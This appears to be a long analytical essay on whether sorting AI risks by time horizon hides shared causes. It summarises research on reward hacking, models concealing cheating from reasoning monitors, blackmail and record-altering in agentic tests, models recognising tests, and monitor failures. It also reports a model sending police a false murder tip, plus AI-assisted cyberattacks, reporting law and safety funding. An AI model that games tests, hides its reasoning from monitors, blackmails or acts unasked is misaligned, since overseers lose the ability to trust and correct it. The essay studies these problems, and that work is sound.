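Penalties can make a fault harder to find. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), whose work Vaid summarises, used a monitor that spotted reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained heavily on that reward, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models could learn to hide their reasoning even when the penalty applied only to their final actions,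 and that they also did so on tasks they had not seen in training.

Companies have a commercial reason to remove cheating that customers notice, and penalizing it during training may achieve that. But if the penalty only makes the cheating harder to notice, the near-term harm shrinks while the long-term risk stays the same or grows.

A model may become broadly misaligned because it has learned that cheating is wrong and that it cheats. If so, teaching it that cheating is acceptable might prevent the broader misalignment. The control experiment with the security class also suggests this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the idea by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then learned to hack on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not protect them from the broader misalignment.

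Safety training based on conversations can also fail to carry over when models act as agents. In tests of a fictional office scenario, Claude models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic found its chat-based safety training insufficient for agents. The company traced the blackmail mainly to online text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, so better graders would not have addressed the original cause. Anthropic says newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

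A good score on an old test may also mean that the model recognises the test. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to report full results for its blackmail scenarios and two similar sets. It explains, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often wrote that it was probably in a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to a real emergency. When researchers used new simulated settings, Anthropic reported agents that altered records and hid changes to code, despite the progress on the original scenarios.

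The most encouraging result in the September assessment is that adding more environments for alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of the training. The company also rebuilt the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had done the most damage. That model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. But each time the newer models did harm, they had first written, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems.

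Vaid's table gives a rough sense of how much a remedy's effect can vary between models. The note that the test was faulty removed about half of the cheating by gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.6-terra, but only 15% of the cheating by gpt-5.6-luna. If a remedy's effect fell as much between early and late harms, the transfer rate would be about 0.3, too low for the cross-cutting project in the earlier example with equal losses. The drop between harms may be quite different, but a remedy that weakens this much between two current models should be tested on the next one before anyone relies on it.

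### Supervising a model stronger than its supervisor

Most of these remedies need a supervisor that can recognise bad work. Park's Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, describes how a stronger model learns to satisfy a supervisor that rewards work it can't fully verify.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels, some of them wrong, from a much weaker model of about GPT-2's ability. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 therefore avoided some of its supervisor's errors, but did worse than it could have with correct labels.

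The method did much worse on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, which is the task most like supervising an assistant. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. When Anthropic tested its newer defences on the earlier incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic has said that as models advance, it becomes harder to monitor them and to reduce reward hacking during training.

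Physical and technical barriers depend less on judging a model's work. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Isolation would have prevented the harm whatever caused the behaviour, but it works only as long as the model can't find a way out.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out what it has learned, which might let them find a fault that never shows in its behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that scored it, and asked four teams to discover what was wrong. The team that failed had only the access of an ordinary user. The three that succeeded could examine both the model's internals and its training data, so their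 success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to emergent misalignment. They identified patterns of internal activity that corresponded to different characters a model can adopt. A "toxic" character had the strongest influence on the misaligned answers. Retraining an affected model on a few hundred good examples was enough to return it to normal, so broad misalignment may sometimes be easy to correct if developers discover it in time.

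Results from models in real use are less clear. For the Claude Mythos 5 incident, interpretability methods only weakly suggested that the model's writing was inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state did. Vaid looked for signs of "permission to cheat" inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on a scale set at 0 for agents working alone and 1 for agents given explicit permission. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the model is far smaller than the ones whose failures caused the real incidents.

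## Shared routes of misuse and shared gaps in outside oversight

Work on misalignment does little about deliberate misuse, but different crimes committed with AI may share causes. People who use AI for fraud today and people who might use it for mass murder later have to get past some of the same barriers.

### From access to harm

A misuse pathway generally has four stages. Someone obtains a capable model. Its safeguards fail to stop them from using it for harm. Nobody notices the misuse while it is happening. Once someone notices, the people who could limit the damage respond too slowly. The table applies these stages to fraud, sexual deepfakes, computer intrusion, and feared attacks on infrastructure or with biological agents.

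| Stage | What all five have in common | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The user needs a model, through a company's service or as a download | Older models are enough for much fraud and many deepfakes; useful help with a biological attack would probably take a stronger one |
| Weak safeguards | The model complies when it should refuse | A fraudulent email can look like an ordinary one; few people have an innocent reason to make the most dangerous biological requests |
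| Little monitoring | The company running the model overlooks repeated misuse | Banks, websites, network engineers and suppliers of biological materials see different warning signs |
| Slow response | The harm grows until someone steps in | Banks freeze payments, websites remove images, engineers isolate machines, health agencies contain outbreaks |

The five kinds of misuse overlap most at the start, so a company that gets better at spotting stolen or resold accounts makes all of them harder. Later, responding to them falls to institutions that have little to do with each other. For example, a faster way to remove fake images won't help contain an outbreak.

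Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, weaken several barriers to misuse. After the download, the developer can't monitor what users do or cut off their access, and users can often remove the safeguards.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks are a good test case because people have classed them as both a near-term and a long-term risk. Companies already deal with them as a nuisance, but they could be catastrophic if attackers used capable AI against power or water supplies.

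The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in an assessment looking ahead to 2027 that AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described much the same situation on 3 November.

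Three weeks later, NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The warning's timeframe of months was roughly right, and the rise had begun weeks before the agency announced it.

The best numbers come from Japan, where the Personal Information Protection Commission published preliminary counts of data breaches through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access").

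| Period in 2026 | All reports | Reports of breaches affecting more than a million people |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 |

The daily rate of reported incidents in October was about five times September's. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), the total since April had already far exceeded the 1,256 incidents reported in the previous financial year.

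These figures overstate the number of separate attacks, because a company and its contractor may both report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one service that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. The commission's counts also don't separate breaches that involved AI from the rest, although *Double Trouble* suggests AI tools helped in many of them.

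On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that the warning uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order. Skinner also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. AI-assisted attacks have fairly clearly increased, but neither agency gave a total, so the size of the increase is unclear.

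An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), is better evidence of a shared route of misuse. It concerned one open-source tool built for security testing. Criminals used it to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and various attackers used it against energy, healthcare and government organisations. The developer withdrew the tool in October, but copies are still spreading. A funder who treated financial crime as near-term and attacks on energy companies as long-term would have put the same tool in both programmes.

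### What a six-month lag allows

Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on a company's new cyber capability may therefore delay wide, unmonitored access to something similar by only about half a year.

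Attackers often don't need the newest capability. The NCSC officials pointed to cheap open models and to people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. Johnson also quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who said attackers were doing well with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

The lag is more useful for judging when the most worrying laboratory results will matter outside the laboratory. NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If the same lag applied to that ability, open-weight models would have it by about mid-2027. The lag estimate compares overall scores, however, so a particular skill could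 spread faster or slower. It also covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be used to date the spread of biological knowledge.

### How far ordinary defences carry over

The NCSC thinks good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The agency adds that none of the weaknesses were new, but the attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

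This suggests that most basic security measures against present crime also protect against the attacks on infrastructure that people fear. In August, American agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to develop tools against industrial controllers, which run pumps and other equipment in the energy and water industries. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that those attackers too were relying on known vulnerabilities. Updating equipment and keeping it off the public internet therefore helps against both thieves and saboteurs.

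It may also help against AI systems that overstep their instructions. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The FBI advises organisations to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that allow only a specific task. These are less useful to a criminal who steals one or a model that finds one by accident, so the measure addresses both misuse and misalignment more directly than most others.

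However, there are several reasons to expect the transfer rate to fall. The first is that AI agents can check more systems than human attackers, so neglecting even a few systems is riskier than it used to be. Suppose a company has 200 systems connected to the internet and has neglected two of them. A human attacker who checks 20 at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one neglected system, while an AI agent that checks all 200 is certain to find both.

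After the December test result, the NCSC advised installing fixes within hours. That isn't always possible. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could exploit browser flaws after the fixes were public but before users received them. AI attacks are currently easy to detect because they generate so much activity, but the NCSC warns that future tools may generate less.

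Response has to speed up as well. The FBI wants organisations to cut off compromised accounts and machines automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security firms already can't take on more work, although others dispute that there is a general shortage. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is less worried by reports that emergency responders are under strain, writing that this "seems like the system working".

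Recommending good practice is also much easier than getting organisations to adopt it. The head of the NCSC blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for far too long. The agency's announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, complained of "tech on the cheap" and predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Most of these organisations have had the advice for years, so a project that publishes it again could have a perfect transfer rate and still achieve nothing at either horizon. Paying a small water company to replace its old equipment would probably do more.

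### The false tip in Philadelphia

Oversight from outside the developer matters for misuse and for misaligned behaviour alike, and a small incident in 2026 exposed a gap in it.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented murder tip. It did almost no direct harm because the police system marked it as spam. But Anderson and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case in October.

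Until then, the people affected had no practical way of knowing that an AI had sent the tip. Whether they found out depended on the company searching its own records and disclosing what it found. A more dangerous action could have gone unnoticed in the same way, though one incident isn't enough to tell how likely that is. Someone would probably have noticed sooner if the model had damaged a system the police relied on.

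### Which incidents a developer has to report

Two American states have set legal deadlines for such reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A first violation of the New York law can cost a developer up to $1 million.

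The definition of an incident matters more than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's parameters, and death or injury results;
- a loss of control over a model causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
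- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The false tip appears to meet none of these conditions. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was slightly broader. It also covered cases in which a model acted without a user's request and hurt nobody, provided the episode was demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Even that version might have excluded the tip, since it is hard to show that spam on a police website raises that risk. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

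California's 15-day deadline also starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it does not limit how many weeks an incident can go unnoticed.

A rough check using the Japanese figures suggests that a high reporting threshold would have hidden the early warning, a slow build-up in breaches, but not the emergency that followed. Companies in Japan must report many small breaches, within three to five days of discovering them, and total reports rose steadily from 163 in May to 303 in September. If the commission had received only reports of breaches affecting more than a million people, it would have seen 6 in April and then 0, 1, 2, 5 and 5 from May to September, too few and too uneven to show a clear trend. It would still have seen the jump to 22 in the first half of October.

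Small incidents may matter even more in AI, because they can reveal a new kind of behaviour as well as a rise in familiar incidents. Anthropic had seen its models search for credentials before the more serious incidents of 2026. A regulator that received reports of only critical incidents would have learned of this behaviour after it had done damage.

A low threshold does, however, create a lot of work for the regulator. At October's rate, the Japanese commission was receiving about 52 reports a day. If each took two hours to assess, that would occupy 13 people full time, and in nearly a quarter of the reports the number of people affected was still unknown. An AI regulator with a small staff could easily miss one serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. A sensible compromise would keep the short deadlines for critical incidents and ask for a quarterly count of minor ones, with a few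 described in detail. An incident as minor as the false tip would then take up one line in a table.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees can reveal what a company has missed or would rather not report, but SB 53's focus on catastrophe limits this kind of oversight too. The act protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. An engineer worried about false police tips would have to rely on California's general employment law, which protects people who report violations of the law.

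Auditors could look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could plant a harmless unauthorised action in a company's test records and see how long its staff took to find it. The result would be relevant to fraud, false tips and loss of control. If auditors check only whether a company has followed its own published rules on catastrophic risk, they will probably learn much less about everyday failures. The audits also don't start until 2028, after the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers to exist.

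### Where biological misuse needs its own measures

Some of the most useful protections against a biological attack do nothing about fraud. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Similarly, banks can delay suspicious payments to prevent fraud, but this doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic. A funder who required every project to address both risks would have to reject all of these measures.

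A shared safeguard can work less well against biological misuse than against fraud. Suppose it stops 90% of attempts of every kind. Fraud might then fall by about 90%. For biological attacks, the main concern is whether any attempt succeeds. If ten groups try independently and each would be certain to succeed without the safeguard, the chance of at least one success falls only from 100% to 65%. That is a 35% reduction, compared with 90% for fraud, so the transfer rate is about 0.4. If each group had only a 1% chance without the safeguard, the overall chance falls from 9.6% to 1%, and the transfer rate is almost 1.

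General safeguards on models are therefore most valuable against biological misuse while such attacks remain difficult for other reasons. If better AI makes the remaining steps easier, the same safeguards will leave more of the danger for specialised work, such as screening DNA orders, to address.

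## How academics and foundations sort risks, and what they paid for

If sorting risks by time horizon leads people to miss shared causes, a research agenda sorted that way and the grants that followed should show signs of it. One such agenda came out of a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the agenda.

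### Four problems, listed twice

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term half covers AI's economic effects, law and ethics, and the computer science of making AI systems robust, which it splits into four problems: verification, validity, security and control. The long-term half has only those four headings.

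| Problem | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proving that a self-driving car's software stays within set limits | Proving the same about a system that repeatedly modifies itself |
| Validity: are those requirements the right ones? | A robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt dumps it out and collects it again | A very capable system manipulates its own reward signal |
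| Security: can outsiders manipulate the system? | Attackers exploit a bug | The system may itself be the attacker and need a "container" |
| Control: can people correct the system once it is running? | A self-driving car hands over to a human | A system lets people switch it off, even though that stops it finishing its task |

The validity row describes reward hacking at both horizons. For verification, validity and security, Russell and colleagues wrote that the short-term research would matter in the long term. Verified low-level software, for example, would remove whole classes of bugs from any later system built on it. They made no such link for control, where the long-term work starts from a different worry, that a capable system would have reasons to avoid being shut down. So Russell and colleagues recognized the shared causes even though they sorted their agenda by time horizon, and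 they gave those causes matching names at both horizons.

Social research on unemployment, inequality, privacy and legal liability appears only in the short-term half, as though these problems would be settled before very capable systems arrived. A funder who strictly followed the long-term list would have paid for no research in economics or law.

### What the Future of Life Institute bought

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million after the conference, and FLI used part of it for a grants competition. According to FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), reviewers would favour research aimed at keeping AI beneficial even if AI far surpassed its current capabilities. Applicants could qualify by studying advanced AI directly, or by studying a near-term problem whose solution would probably be a first step towards solving a long-term one. FLI therefore sorted research by time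 horizon but allowed for work that addressed both near-term and long-term problems.

Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) AI safety grants in 2015, and 37 won. The awards listed in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* range from $20,000, for a study of whether machines could learn concepts as people do, to $1.5 million, for an Oxford–Cambridge research centre. Bostrom led the proposal for the centre, which was to focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI and received more than four times as much as any other project. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total for the round at $7.1 million, its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts it at $6.5 million, and the listed awards add up to $6.7 million.

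The public summaries are detailed enough to sort the grants by horizon and, more roughly, by cause. In the table below, a grant is long-term if its summary is mainly about AI at or above human level, or about a fully automated economy. It is near-term if the summary is mainly about existing methods, or about systems in use or expected soon. The remaining summaries cover both or suggest no date.

| What the grant addressed | Near-term | Both or undated | Long-term | All |
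|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with the wrong aims or values | 3 grants, $0.57m | 5 grants, $0.84m | 4 grants, $0.60m | 12 grants, $2.01m |
| Systems that fail unexpectedly or that nobody can check | 8 grants, $1.46m | 1 grant, $0.10m | 1 grant, $0.04m | 10 grants, $1.60m |
| Weak law, policy, markets or professional standards | 5 grants, $0.70m | 2 grants, $0.33m | 2 grants, $1.58m | 9 grants, $2.60m |
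| No single cause (forecasting, strategy, training people) | None | 1 grant, $0.09m | 5 grants, $0.41m | 6 grants, $0.49m |
| All | 16 grants, $2.74m | 9 grants, $1.35m | 12 grants, $2.61m | 37 grants, $6.70m |

A competition that gave priority to advanced AI spent slightly more on near-term projects than on long-term ones. Excluding Bostrom's centre, near-term projects received 53% of the money and long-term ones 21%. Someone else reading the summaries would classify a few grants differently, and the nine grants in the middle could put either category ahead overall. But no reasonable classification would show that the competition ignored present systems.

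Most of the near-term money went to reliability. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 for systems that detect unfamiliar situations and ask people for help. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received the same amount to study how trading programs could destabilise financial markets. Heather Roff insisted in her summary of a $136,918 project on autonomous weapons that the problem was already pressing, not one for the distant future.

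FLI also funded some of the work missing from the agenda. One grant paid for research on tax and subsidy policy during a transition to a fully automated economy, and Bostrom's centre was to work on policy for superintelligent AI. Another grant, described in FLI's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, gave Cotton-Barratt $119,670 to model how to divide safety work between time horizons.

However, none of the 37 projects is mainly about discrimination or privacy, even though the call named privacy as a suitable topic. The near-term projects that won funding were mostly technical ones that people worried about advanced AI would also find useful. Applying the priority rule would produce this pattern, but so would a long-term label that filtered out work relevant only to present harms.

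Applicants asked FLI for $105 million in all, and FLI rejected about seven applications in eight. The rejected proposals are confidential, so we can't use them to check whether the label filtered out good projects on discrimination or whether nobody proposed one.

### Later schemes, with and without dates

In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues worried about a growing divide between short-term and long-term work, and offered ten recommendations meant to serve both. Despite its title, the paper's headings don't refer to time. The group leads the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a permanent series of reports on how AI affects society, and Conitzer had also won one of the 2015 grants.

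Most of the ten are defined by subject, such as regulation, disinformation, jobs or diplomacy. One is a call for more money for safety, fairness, accuracy and reliability as a single package, which would suit a project on a cause shared by problems in those areas. Another, called "Deep Currents", covers slow psychological and cultural effects such as dependence on AI companions. It includes social harms among long-term concerns, which the 2015 agenda did not.

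The list still has a separate recommendation for catastrophic outcomes, which could bring the old problem back. The monitoring tools in the foundation example could fit under scientific foundations (which include human oversight), safety, regulation or catastrophic outcomes. If each recommendation had its own officer, each of the four might count only part of the tools' value. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that the list is broad, and they don't rank the ten recommendations or suggest amounts, so it would be hard to use the list to choose between two grants.

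Other researchers have sorted risks without using dates as the main division. In *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind grouped 21 risks into six areas by kind of harm, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. A 2022 version also marked each risk as observed or anticipated, which brought time back in, but only to show whether there was evidence of the harm yet. None of the six areas is about people losing control of an AI system, so dropping the dates did not make the scheme cover both near-term and long-term risks.

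*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, has the opposite emphasis and sorts risks by source: malicious use, races between developers or states, careless organisations, and rogue AI. Races and carelessness are good candidates for shared causes, because both can lead developers to skimp on safety. But the paper is about catastrophe, so a funder would need other sources to learn how much ordinary harm the same carelessness does.

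Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale risks by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they intended it. In the first type, responsibility is so widely spread that nobody in particular is to blame. In the next three, an AI product has a bigger effect than its makers expected, a worse effect than they expected, or a harmful effect that they know about but allow to continue. The last two types are deliberate harm by criminals and by states. *TASRA* doesn't sort risks by date, unlike the 2015 agenda, which Russell also helped write.

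### The MIT repository and its two taxonomies

A group at MIT set out to collect the many schemes in circulation. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, up from just over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (December 2025).

The repository sorts every risk in two ways. Its Domain Taxonomy describes the subject of the risk, using seven domains and 24 subdomains:

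- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on AI
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- failures and limitations of AI systems, including systems that pursue their own goals

The Causal Taxonomy classifies a risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Each of these three categories also has an "other" option for unclear cases.

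The third question is labelled "timing", but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines this as whether a risk arises before or after an AI system is deployed, not how many years away it is. An unfair loan decision this year and a takeover by a superintelligent AI in 2050 would both be post-deployment risks. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that 65% of the risks in the first version, from 2024, arose after deployment and 10% before it. These figures don't show whether most AI risks are near-term or long-term.

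The counts also measure how often people have written about a risk, which may have little to do with its size. They are more useful for finding gaps. Neil Thompson, one of the repository's researchers, told ITPro that the team wanted to notice if everyone was concentrating on one type of risk and overlooking others of similar importance. A foundation could check its own grants the same way by assigning each one to a domain and looking for domains with no grants.

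### One faulty program, three schemes

Suppose a coding agent can't make a program work, so it fakes the test results. A hospital installs the program, which then fails. Here is where three of the schemes would put this case and what each might lead a funder to support.

| Scheme | Where the case belongs | What a funder might buy |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 agenda | Short-term validity | Better tests for current coding agents, with reward manipulation by advanced systems left to a separate long-term grant |
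| Critch and Russell's | "Worse than expected" if the developer did not know about the cheating, "willful indifference" if it did | Testing before release in the first case; audits, liability law and protection for whistleblowers in the second |
| The MIT repository | Caused by an AI, after deployment, in the domain of system failures | Monitoring of AI systems in use |

All three are reasonable things to fund, and a rich funder could fund them all. A poorer one would probably let the scheme it happened to use guide its choice. It could split one problem into two grants if it used the 2015 agenda. If it used Critch and Russell's scheme, it would look at the company and might never ask how the agent learned to cheat.

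The MIT scheme has no time horizons, but it can still draw attention away from a shared cause. The harm happened after deployment, but the agent probably learned to cheat during training. A funder who relied on the timing label might fund monitoring and neglect the training. Reward hacking does appear under the subdomain on AI systems with conflicting goals, as something that enters during design and development, but a hurried reader might file the case under lack of robustness and miss the connection.

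A foundation could measure fairly cheaply how much the headings influence real decisions. It could give two review panels the same proposals, sorted by time horizon for one panel and by cause for the other, and compare what the panels choose.

### Two groups of foundations

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the 2015 competition and later became a leading funder of work on advanced AI. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its grants from the first few years resemble FLI's in mixing a long-term purpose with work on existing systems:

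- Percy Liang of Stanford had received $255,160 from FLI for research on systems that detect their own failures. Open Philanthropy then gave Stanford $1,337,600 over four years from 2017 for safety research by Liang and three students, under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI.
- Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for machine learning security, also at Stanford. It thought that studying how models behave in the worst case was a promising way to make sure they were "doing the right thing" in general.
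- One of the students in Open Philanthropy's 2018 fellowship programme wanted to make machine learning provably reliable and fair.

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million, roughly six times the total for the FLI round. The call covered 21 research areas, including jailbreaks, the tricks people already use to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

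The Ford and MacArthur foundations are among the main funders of work on AI's present effects on people. In November 2023 they and eight other foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 they and eight others launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment covering democracy, education, culture, work and security.

Neither the $500 million nor the $40 million is a total for one time horizon, so the two figures are not evidence that present harms get more than ten times as much money. Humanity AI's $500 million averages $100 million a year across ten foundations, and some of it will go to teaching and the arts. The $40 million was for a single call from a single funder, which also pays for AI policy and for training researchers. The topics don't divide neatly by time horizon either, since research on jailbreaks can reduce harm this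 year and the effects of AI on work and democracy could last for decades.

We can't tell from these funders' headings what share of their money goes to shared causes. Someone would have to read the grants one by one, as with FLI's 37, and then estimate how well each project's results would transfer.

### What the label changed and what people already believed

Most of the money seems to have followed beliefs that people held before anyone drew up the categories. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the organisation had already made risks from AI a priority in March 2015, within a programme on global catastrophes. It decided to contribute to the competition about two months later, after reading the proposals. Musk said the pledge was a response to leading researchers who thought AI safety was important, and added, "I agree with them". Ford had funded work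 on inequality for years before chatbots existed, so it would very likely have been interested in how AI treats poor people whatever researchers called the subject.

The agenda, the competition and the later grants also involved some of the same people. Max Tegmark helped write the agenda and was president of FLI. Daniel Dewey, who also helped write the agenda, helped run the competition, then joined Open Philanthropy and investigated the grant for machine learning security. When the same person writes the categories and recommends the grants, a match between the two is weak evidence that the categories influenced the grants.

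An individual's judgement could matter more than the heading a proposal came under. Looking back at the competition after a year and a half, Open Philanthropy reported that Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers and now the head of Anthropic, had argued for 11 proposals in the first round of review. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants.

Some signs suggest that the label itself had an effect. The US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell then pressed for language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for research. If that language influenced the awards, public money went to research on ordinary systems because of an agenda motivated by concern about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a US military programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific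 evidence.

The label may have changed how applicants described their research more than what they studied. Open Philanthropy became more worried that some had relabelled work they would have done anyway as AI safety. It also thought eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who would probably have pursued similar projects without the competition. But it counted nine projects that looked promising and were unlikely to have happened otherwise, and another four that seemed especially good for the growth of the field. It had not examined the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

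This is modest evidence against the idea that a long-term label deprives cross-cutting work of funding. The competition existed because of concern about advanced AI, and without it the 16 near-term projects would have had to find money elsewhere, which some probably could have done. We can infer much less about projects devoted mainly to discrimination or privacy, because none of them won a grant and perhaps none was ever considered for one.

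Administrative rules may have distorted the 2015 grants at least as much as the time horizon did. Musk's money had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, which made one-year and two-year projects awkward to fund until Open Philanthropy's contribution eased the problem. FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure for small budgets might have led some strong teams to withdraw, which might partly explain why so few projects were on deep learning. Deep learning, the method behind today's most capable systems, would have been a good subject for a funder with either time horizon.

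## How AI companies sort risks, and what they staffed and tested

Unlike a foundation, which can fund only what people propose, an AI company decides for itself which safety teams to create, how much computing power they get and which tests a model must pass before release. In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work largely by how advanced the models were, and so roughly by how far off the danger seemed.

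### Three teams for three kinds of model

OpenAI first set up the team with the most distant target, which was to work out how people could control superintelligence (*Introducing Superalignment*, July 2023). *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a second team, which the company added in October. OpenAI's (2023) statement for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain explains how both teams fitted alongside a third, Safety Systems.

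| Team | Models it was for | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | The best models OpenAI had to release | Make sure people could use them safely |
| Preparedness | Those of the near future, up to human-level AI | Measure, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Superalignment | AI much smarter than people | Find a way to make it follow human intentions |

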